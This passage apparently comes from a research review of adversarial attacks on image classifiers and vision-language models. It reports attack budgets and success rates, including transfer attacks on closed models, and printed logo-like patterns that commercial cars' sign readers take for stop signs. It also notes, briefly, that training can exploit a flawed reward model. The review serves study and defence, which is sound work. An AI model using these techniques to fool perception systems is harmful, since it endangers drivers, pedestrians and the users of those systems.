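*Adversarial Vulnerability of Relational Reasoning in LVLMs* (Banerjee and Saifuddin, 2026) tested Google's Gemma 4 alongside LLaVA. Attacks limited to 4/255 lowered Gemma 4's accuracy on GQA, another set of questions about photographs, from 56.3% to 42.2%, and LLaVA's from 63.1% to 42.8%. Random noise within the same limit changed each model's accuracy by less than a point. With the FARE encoder, the attacks lowered LLaVA's accuracy only from 56.0% to 53.7%.

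The attack was fairly weak, with ten PGD steps aimed at the encoder alone, so these figures probably overstate robustness. Gemma 4 did much worse on questions about chest X-rays, where the same attack cut its accuracy from 76.4% to 17.4%.

An overall score can hide which abilities an attack damages. On GQA, Gemma 4 lost 8.1 points on questions about single objects and 15.5 on questions about relations, such as whether one object is to the left of another. LLaVA showed the same pattern, including on a subset where each picture had equal numbers of both types of question. On the X-rays, however, Gemma 4 lost more on questions about whether something was present than on questions about where it was.

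An attacker can also replace what a model reports seeing. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, altered photographs so that every image token resembled the corresponding token of a target picture. They counted a replacement as complete only if the model named the target object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the original object was. These are the results for two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 469 pairs of pictures:

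| Budget | Qwen2.5-VL, confirms the target | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement | Qwen3-VL, confirms the target | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.8% | 6.8% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| 4/255 | 79.5% | 33.0% | 80.6% | 38.2% |
| 8/255 | 96.4% | 66.1% | 98.3% | 64.4% |

The newer model was no more robust than the older one. Many of the partial replacements were mixtures of the two pictures. Even in one attack that successfully changed a dog into a cat, Qwen3-VL described the cat as lying on the stone steps from the dog's photograph. Videos were easier to attack, perhaps because a video gives the attacker many more values to change. At 1/255, replacement was complete in 35.9% of video cases.

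Weaker attacks can make the same family of models look safer. *PA-Attack* (2026) only reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on questions about everyday scenes from 73.3% to 57.0% at 8/255. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) found that the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B resisted attacks with low budgets but became increasingly vulnerable as the budgets grew. Some of these differences may come from the models, but the studies also used different attacks, tasks and definitions of success.

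### Closed models

Attacks on closed models rely on transfer from open networks. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They altered 1,000 photographs by up to 16/255 so that five open networks would respond to each one as they did to an unrelated target picture. A closed model then described both the altered photograph and the target. GPT-4o scored the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

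| Closed model | Earlier attack (MPCAttack) | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The later OpenAI and Anthropic models were somewhat harder to fool than the earlier ones, and the later Google model was slightly easier. Most of these differences are smaller than the gain from a better attack. Ordinary image processing weakened the attack but didn't stop it. In a test on 100 pairs and six closed models, saving the altered pictures as JPEG files lowered the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best of six defences lowered it to 58.7%.

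Attacks also transfer to models used outside their APIs. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 describing an altered image of a panda as a dog on their normal websites. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

According to Zhang and colleagues, transfer attacks typically use perturbation budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, and people looking for alterations often notice the larger. With access to the models' weights, their own attack made both Qwen models confirm the target in about 80% of cases with a budget of only 4/255.

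Attackers don't have access to the gradients of closed models, and no published test measures how these models would perform against an attacker who did. The larger budgets therefore don't show that closed models are more robust than open ones.

The success rates also depend on how similar the two descriptions have to be. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) tested stricter thresholds on six closed models. At a threshold of 0.8, its new attack succeeded 17.7% to 54.3% of the time, depending on the model. An older attack succeeded 2.1% to 22.4% of the time at that threshold and only 0.2% to 6.4% at 0.9. So in a typical success, the model reports the target's main subject but often gets other details wrong.

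### More computation at answering time

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and longer reasoning takes more computation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), a study from OpenAI, found that this extra computation reduced the success rate of many text attacks to nearly zero but helped much less with images. On Attack-Bard, a set of 200 photographs with transferred perturbations of up to 16/255, the success rate of attacks on a version of OpenAI's o1 model fell from 46% to 39% at the highest level of computation shown.

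In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) proposed as an explanation that reasoning can help a model follow an instruction to resist an attack, but only if the model can still interpret the attacked image. Extra computation should therefore help most when training has already exposed the model to similar images. They tested this on six models with different amounts of adversarial training.

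In one experiment, five of the models classified the Attack-Bard photographs, first answering immediately and then after up to 500 tokens of reasoning. The LLaVA models chose from 30 labels, and the two larger models chose from 1,000. The last two columns show how many percentage points the attack took off each model's accuracy.

| Model | Attacked images, immediate answer | Attacked images, with reasoning | Loss to the attack, immediate answer | Loss to the attack, with reasoning |
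|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, ordinary CLIP | 38.0% | 44.5% | 31.5 | 37.5 |
| LLaVA, FARE | 56.0% | 65.5% | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| LLaVA, ΔCLIP, whole model trained on attacks | 62.0% | 73.0% | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 27.0% | 27.5% | 36.5 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 13.0% | 18.0% | 44.0 | 49.5 |

Reasoning significantly improved accuracy on attacked images only for the two robust models, at the study's 1% level. But with 200 images, the difference between FARE's 9.5-point gain and ordinary LLaVA's 6.5-point gain could easily be chance. Reasoning made the robust models better classifiers in general, raising their accuracy about as much on unaltered images, so the gap between their accuracy on unaltered and attacked images stayed about the same. The gap grew for the other three models because their accuracy rose more on unaltered images than on attacked ones.

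The sixth model, InternVL 3.5 with 20 billion weights, had been trained to reason at length. On attacked images, thousands of tokens of reasoning helped it little at first. After McDonald and colleagues fine-tuned its encoder to resist attacks, longer reasoning helped significantly. This comparison is cleaner because only the encoder changed.

The study also used white-box attacks, but with longer questions instead of longer reasoning. In one example, the attacker tried to make LLaVA call a football a cube. The question included a sentence stating that the ball was round, repeated up to five times, and told the model to trust the text if it conflicted with the picture. Across 12 such tests, McDonald and colleagues counted the PGD steps that the attacker needed:

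| LLaVA version | Budget | Sentence left out | Repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 16/255 | 18.8 | 27.2 |
| Ordinary CLIP | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE | 64/255 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| ΔCLIP, whole model trained on attacks | 64/255 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

At 16/255, the attack on the most robust model did not succeed within 100 steps even without the extra sentence. At 64/255, repeating the sentence more than doubled the number of steps the attack needed. This fits the hypothesis, but the repeated sentence contained the correct answer, so the model could have taken it from the text. The step count also measures the attacker's effort, not the smallest perturbation that works. At 64/255, which is a very large budget, the successful attack on the robust model visibly changed the ball into something like a cube, so the original answer may no longer have been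 correct.

### Why text is different

An attacker can change thousands of pixel values by 1/255 each without anyone noticing. In text, the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a character, which a reader can see, apart from tricks such as look-alike letters from another alphabet. Whether the reader notices a typo or a substituted word depends on attention and meaning, not on the limits of eyesight. A detection threshold measured in pixel values therefore has no direct counterpart in text.

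The discrete steps also make gradients less useful. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers and can compute a gradient for that list, but a small step along the gradient rarely produces the list for another word. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that attacks written by hand still worked better against language models than automatic searches did, whereas automatic attacks on image classifiers had long outperformed people.

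They argue more broadly that robustness has become harder to define as well as to achieve. A classifier's designer can specify a task, a budget such as 8/255, and accuracy as the measure of success. A language model produces free text for many purposes, and researchers rarely set any limit on the input. Judging success often requires another language model, which may make mistakes or be fooled itself. Companies also update closed models without notice, so nobody can reliably repeat an earlier test.

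Rando and colleagues acknowledge the counterargument that this difficulty comes from finally studying real security problems instead of artificial ones. They see value in demonstrating real harms even when the terms are vague, but they recommend narrow, formal problems for scientific understanding. They give small image perturbations as an example and note that the problem is still largely unsolved after a decade of work.

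A pixel budget limits image attacks on vision-language models as precisely as it limits attacks on classifiers, but success is harder to judge because an open-ended description has no single correct wording. Researchers can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking the model multiple-choice questions, or by asking it separately whether the original object and the target object are present.

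## What level of robustness would count as a solution?

Whether defences are close to solving the problem depends on the standard. The table lists six possible standards, with the closest existing measurement for each.

| Standard | Closest measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at a fixed budget | Most robust CIFAR-10 network in L2, budget 0.5 | 95.5% clean, 87.3% under attack |
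| Human-level accuracy on validly labelled images | Attacked CIFAR-10 images without the invalid ones | 79.5%, people 96.5% |
| Minimum perturbation above the detection threshold on nearly every image | Best ImageNet networks at 4/255 | About 62% of images |
| Answers change only when people's would | Agreement on pictures designed to divide robust networks | 67% with a person, 81% between two people |
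| No practical route to catastrophic exploitation | Attacks on sign readers in commercial cars | 6.7% for hiding signs, 97% for faking them |
| Failure rates like those in computer security | Share of CIFAR-10 images misclassified under attack at 8/255 | About one in four |

### Equal accuracy at a fixed budget

Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. The two are equal when no perturbation within the budget makes a correct answer wrong. A network that labels every CIFAR-10 image a cat has 10% accuracy on both measures, so a solution must also have high clean accuracy. The best L2 network's robust accuracy is about eight points below its clean accuracy, and Bunzel found that robust networks on the L2 list also lose the least clean accuracy on average.

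A network can meet this standard and still be wrong. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, examined an MNIST network that was proven to label 87% of test digits correctly under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. They altered 100 digits within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. A program did this by finding the most similar training digit of another class, after small shifts and rotations. They also altered digits by hand.

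People gave a new label to 37% of the program's digits and 88% of the handmade ones. The network agreed with people on 60% of the program's digits and 12% of the handmade ones, while guessing would give 10%. The proof was correct and the network kept its original answers, even though people now read many of the digits differently.

A change of 0.4 is about 13 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, so the problem is much smaller on CIFAR-10. But attacks within that budget still made about 7% of the test images invalid.

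### Human accuracy on valid images

Removing the invalid images makes the target fairer. On the remaining 9,273 test images, the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues makes 1,902 mistakes and an average person makes about 330, so a network at the human level would make about a sixth as many mistakes as theirs.

The standard excludes the attacked picture of a horse that could pass for a dog, so a network can call it either animal without affecting its score. The standard therefore doesn't test whether a network's label changes along with people's when the object in a picture really changes.

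A network can also match people's average accuracy while making very different mistakes. People tend to misclassify unclear pictures. A network with the same number of errors might call a clearly visible truck a frog, and an attacker could look for such pictures.

### Changes that people can see

A defense meets a third standard if attackers can fool the classifier only by making a visible change. For photographs of ImageNet size, careful viewers start to notice standard attacks at a budget of around 4/255, where the best networks keep about 62% accuracy. These networks misclassify more than half of the remaining 38% of images even without an attack.

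Visibility protects a system only if somebody looks at the image and can act on what they see. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real system whose attacker would need a change that nobody could distinguish from the original. They found no compelling example. They sorted attackers by the limits on what they can submit:

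| Limit on the attacker | Example | Does it help if the change has to be visible? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody may be able to tell the image from the original | No compelling example | Yes |
| The original content must remain | Streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter | No, because the viewers want the match and accept visible changes |
| The input must not look suspicious | A banned person passing a face-recognition camera and guards | Somewhat, because guards may notice an odd disguise |
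| The input must deliver some content | Advertising sent as an image to avoid a spam filter | Very little |
| None | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition | No |

Gilmer and colleagues note that a subtle change can still help an attacker by making the attack easier to deny or letting it go unnoticed for longer. Raising the minimum perturbation an attack needs therefore has some value wherever people review images, even if only after the machine has acted.

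Robustness to small changes has less value against attackers who don't need to be subtle. Gilmer and colleagues showed this with the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists most L-infinity attacks of up to 0.3. They changed only background pixels more than two steps from a bright stroke, but by any amount. The digits were still easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Another attack, which drew a line across the digit in a random direction, needed no access to the weights and typically produced an error within six tries.

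A larger norm budget would not solve this, because a budget big enough to include the background changes would also include pictures of other digits.

### Printed patches and road signs

A self-driving car responds to road signs using camera images, and nobody compares the sign with an unaltered copy. Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker can put a bag over a stop sign or knock it down without knowing anything about neural networks. Designers of self-driving cars have to handle missing signs anyway.

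Printed attacks can be plainly visible and still work. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) describes patches for the edges of traffic signs. They fooled a sign classifier close to 80% of the time when printed and photographed, if the attacker had the classifier's weights. The prints were on A4 paper, much smaller than real signs.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make patterns that look like logos or graffiti to people but that recognition systems classify as stop or speed-limit signs. An attacker could print such a pattern on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van. The patterns worked 83.3% of the time on average in physical tests at various distances, angles and light levels, and 97% of the time on the sign readers of two commercial car brands.

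Hiding a real sign from a commercial car is much harder. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published attacks on four car models, using stop signs and 25-mph signs. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, two worked every time and 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The average in the original papers was 51.6%.

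The researchers suggest that memory is a major reason. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it keeps the sign in memory until it has driven past. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attack that uses a fake sign has to succeed only once.

Suppose a car has 20 independent chances to detect a sign. A patch that hides the sign 90% of the time will hide it all 20 times with a probability of 0.9²⁰, or 12%. A fake sign that fools the car only 10% of the time will fool it at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Successive camera images are not independent, so the true difference is probably smaller. The high success rate of the fake signs fits this explanation, although the two studies used different attacks.

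### When the attacker chooses the image

The visibility standard allows some exceptions, and the acceptable number depends on how many images an attacker can try. If a share s of images can be attacked below the detection threshold, an attacker who tries k random images finds at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Share of vulnerable images | 1 try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
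|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 network is near the first row at 8/255. If 1% of images are vulnerable, an attacker who has to use one particular photograph, such as a victim's portrait, has a 1% chance of succeeding. An attacker who can use any image and has a copy of the network can test millions in private, so even 0.001% is too many.

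An attacker with that much choice may not need to perturb an image at all. The same CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered test images, so there is a 48% chance that it gets at least one of ten random images wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack and note that it becomes easier when a defence lowers clean accuracy. They give the example of people using ordinary objects, such as a granola bar and a traffic cone, to fool a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog.

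Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with part of this argument. In Goodfellow's view, the total number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them. A designer should estimate how often attackers will appear and choose the network that makes the fewest mistakes in those conditions. If all mistakes are equally costly, a robust network is the better choice when the share of attacked inputs exceeds

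loss of clean accuracy ÷ (loss of clean accuracy + gain in robust accuracy)

The break-even point for Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18 at 8/255 is 9.8 ÷ (9.8 + 49.1), or about 17%. It was 7.1% in an example Gilmer and colleagues give for another defence.

### Changing only when people would

Zack M. Davis describes a robust classifier as one whose answer changes only when a person's would. A full version of this standard also requires the classifier's answer to change whenever a person's does.

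This standard cannot be written as an L2 budget. When Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, the change had an L2 norm of 19, the same as random noise that left the bird easy to recognise.

A better distance measure would be extremely hard to find. If a measure always put two pictures with the same human label closer together than two with different labels, anyone could build a perfect classifier by giving each new picture the label of its nearest labelled example. Tramèr and colleagues used this argument to prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as solving the original classification problem.

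Tests of this standard therefore need human answers. The experiment by Reznik and colleagues comes closest to such a test, but it used generated pictures, which provide more evidence about unusual inputs than about slightly altered photographs.

Copying people also means copying their mistakes. If most people misread an altered photograph, a network meets this standard only by misreading it too.

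### No practical route to catastrophe

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, considers adversarial robustness solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause catastrophic outcomes. FAR.AI intends this as a low bar. A system could meet it even if attackers could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. It could even temporarily lose most of its resources, provided the loss did no permanent harm and the attackers eventually ran out of such tricks.

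They gave a 20% probability that researchers would meet this standard before AI transforms society, 45% that they would do so afterwards, and 35% that they never would.

FAR.AI's main example is KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. Researchers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of games against a superhuman version of the program. Losing at Go is not a catastrophe, so this failure is compatible with the standard. FAR.AI uses the case to argue that a system can far exceed human ability and still be easy to exploit.

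FAR.AI is more worried about models that help train other AI systems. In one common method, a reward model scores a second model's answers, and training pushes the second model towards high scores. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training may find them, much as a gradient attack finds adversarial perturbations. This can happen without anyone intending an attack, and a person may never inspect the answers.

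For image classifiers, the road tests come closest to this standard because they measure a whole car's response. A car that keeps detected signs in memory resists hiding attacks better, even if its classifier is no more robust. This memory may also make fake signs more effective, so a designer has to consider both kinds of attack. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for robust models, because other design choices could reduce the risk without the loss of accuracy that comes with robustness.

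The definition leaves open how much harm counts as catastrophic. Tricking one car into an unnecessary emergency stop could kill people but would probably not count, while doing the same to thousands of cars at once might. It is also hard to tell whether a system has gone unexploited because nobody can exploit it or because nobody has tried.

### Failure rates from computer security

Carlini, in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, compares the attack success rates that different fields expect, and credits the comparison to the computer scientist David Evans:

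| Field | Expected success rate of attacks | Rate at which a defence counts as broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
| Systems security | 2⁻³², about one in 4 billion | 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹, one in two | 2⁰, every attack |

Cryptographers would consider a cipher broken if an attacker's tiny chance of success doubled, while a classifier that fails on a quarter of attacked images counts as good by the standards of its field.

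The usual tests could not detect failure rates as low as 2⁻³², or about one in 4 billion. If an attack fooled the classifier on none of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of 2⁻³² would take about 13 billion images. Even then, a better attack might succeed where the first one failed, so only a proof could realistically provide such assurance.

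Randomized smoothing can make the risk of error in a single certificate tiny with only a small loss of certified radius. With noise of σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies that all get the same label, the radius is 1.91 if the certificate is allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and about 1.76 if that chance is reduced to 2⁻³². The difficulty is that many images get no useful certificate, even from the best certified networks.

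The comparison with cryptography is also imperfect, because an attacker may be able to choose the images over which a classifier's failure rate is measured. A cipher's failure rate is usually calculated over secret keys chosen at random, which the attacker cannot influence. Carlini likens the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s.

Carlini's talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* explains that failure under attack matters even if no attacker exists, because a system that a determined adversary can't make fail is very unlikely to fail by chance. Carlini also allows that the standard problem, in which the attacker knows everything about the network and can change any pixel, may have been too hard.

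### Yudkowsky and Christiano

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would keep producing functions with "weird squiggles". He meant inputs that the network treats as similar to its training data, but for which its output differs from what its designers intended. He did not expect a competitive method without these squiggles to exist by the time people were trying to build human-level AI from machine learning, and he thought no practical amount of extra computing power would remove them.

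Christiano answered that a network probably needs more capacity, and so more data, to classify every perturbed image correctly than to get most images right. Christiano thought adversarial training would probably work with enough capacity and data.

These predictions conflict less than they seem to, because Christiano did not say how much capacity would be enough, while Yudkowsky was talking about amounts that people could obtain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that scaling up the 2024 method to the human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, which is compatible with both views. The evidence would favour Christiano if failures on valid images keep falling towards zero as networks and datasets grow, and Yudkowsky if they level off well above zero or if stronger attacks keep finding new failures.

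Yudkowsky's forecast about timing has held so far. Several companies are openly trying to build human-level AI, and the best defences still fail on about a quarter of CIFAR-10 images. But a perfect score at 8/255 wouldn't settle the larger argument, because he had in mind a powerful intelligence searching for failures, which wouldn't be limited to small pixel changes.

They also disagreed about what success requires. Christiano aimed for a system that never fails catastrophically, even if it has to be very cautious to leave a wide safety margin. The system would not need to reproduce human judgement exactly, and Christiano expected to keep training it on the unusual inputs it encounters. A comparable image classifier might sometimes confuse a cat with a dog but would never mistake a pedestrian for an empty road. Yudkowsky doubted that training for any such property would reliably produce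 it, because the trained system would meet the goal in most cases but still contain irregularities.

### Davis, Wei Dai and Fort

Davis saw the perception experiments as some evidence for Christiano's side. If attacks on a robust network also change what people see, the network has probably learned some of the features that people use, and better methods or more computation might remove the remaining irregularities. If so, networks should agree with people more often as they become more robust. Robust networks do seem closer to people than standard ones, but among robust networks, Reznik and colleagues found no significant improvement with higher robust accuracy. Davis did not treat the experiments as proof, and warned that a system can be right on nearly all natural inputs and still fail on unusual ones found by a powerful search.

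Wei Dai, replying to Davis, objected that adversarial training treats symptoms of the underlying problem, which in Dai's view is that networks rely too much on fine detail and give confident answers even when an object's texture and overall shape point to different classes. Adversarial training also requires someone to specify the allowed attacks and know the correct label of every altered input. That is feasible for small changes to photographs but much harder for an AI system that searches for new plans.

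If Dai is right, training against one kind of attack will leave a network open to others. The review *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths and found worst-case accuracy below random guessing. That supports Dai, although the worst case may depend heavily on the strongest settings. Training with the perceptual distance LPIPS is a partial counterexample, since it improved resistance to several attacks not used in training.

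Larger networks may also fix some of the underlying problem. Dai discussed a test in which an object's shape and texture conflict. People go by shape 96% of the time, and a vision transformer with 22 billion weights did so 87% of the time, more than any earlier network. Dai was unsure whether this came from size alone or from other design choices.

Stanislav Fort, co-author of the multi-resolution ensemble, regards image classification as a small version of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down the rule they use, so they train a machine on examples instead. The machine matches their answers on almost every ordinary test but fails when someone searches for images on which they differ. Human values are also hard to write down, so Fort expects similar hidden failures in alignment and argues that researchers should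 solve the simpler visual problem first.

Fort considers adversarial training a brute-force method that removes errors one at a time, and expects designs inspired by biology to do better. This remedy differs from Christiano's, and the evidence for it is weak so far, since a stronger attack reduced the multi-resolution ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 11.3%. Fort also believes that people have no comparable weakness, even to an attacker with full access to the brain, but the experiments on monkeys have not settled that question.

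Fort and Carlini agree that image classification is the easier problem, but they draw opposite lessons from the slow progress on it. Fort wants more work on vision because alignment will run into the same difficulty. Carlini advises alignment researchers to choose problems they can solve without first solving adversarial examples. FAR.AI leans toward Carlini's view and prefers to look for alignment methods that still work when some of the models involved are easy to fool.
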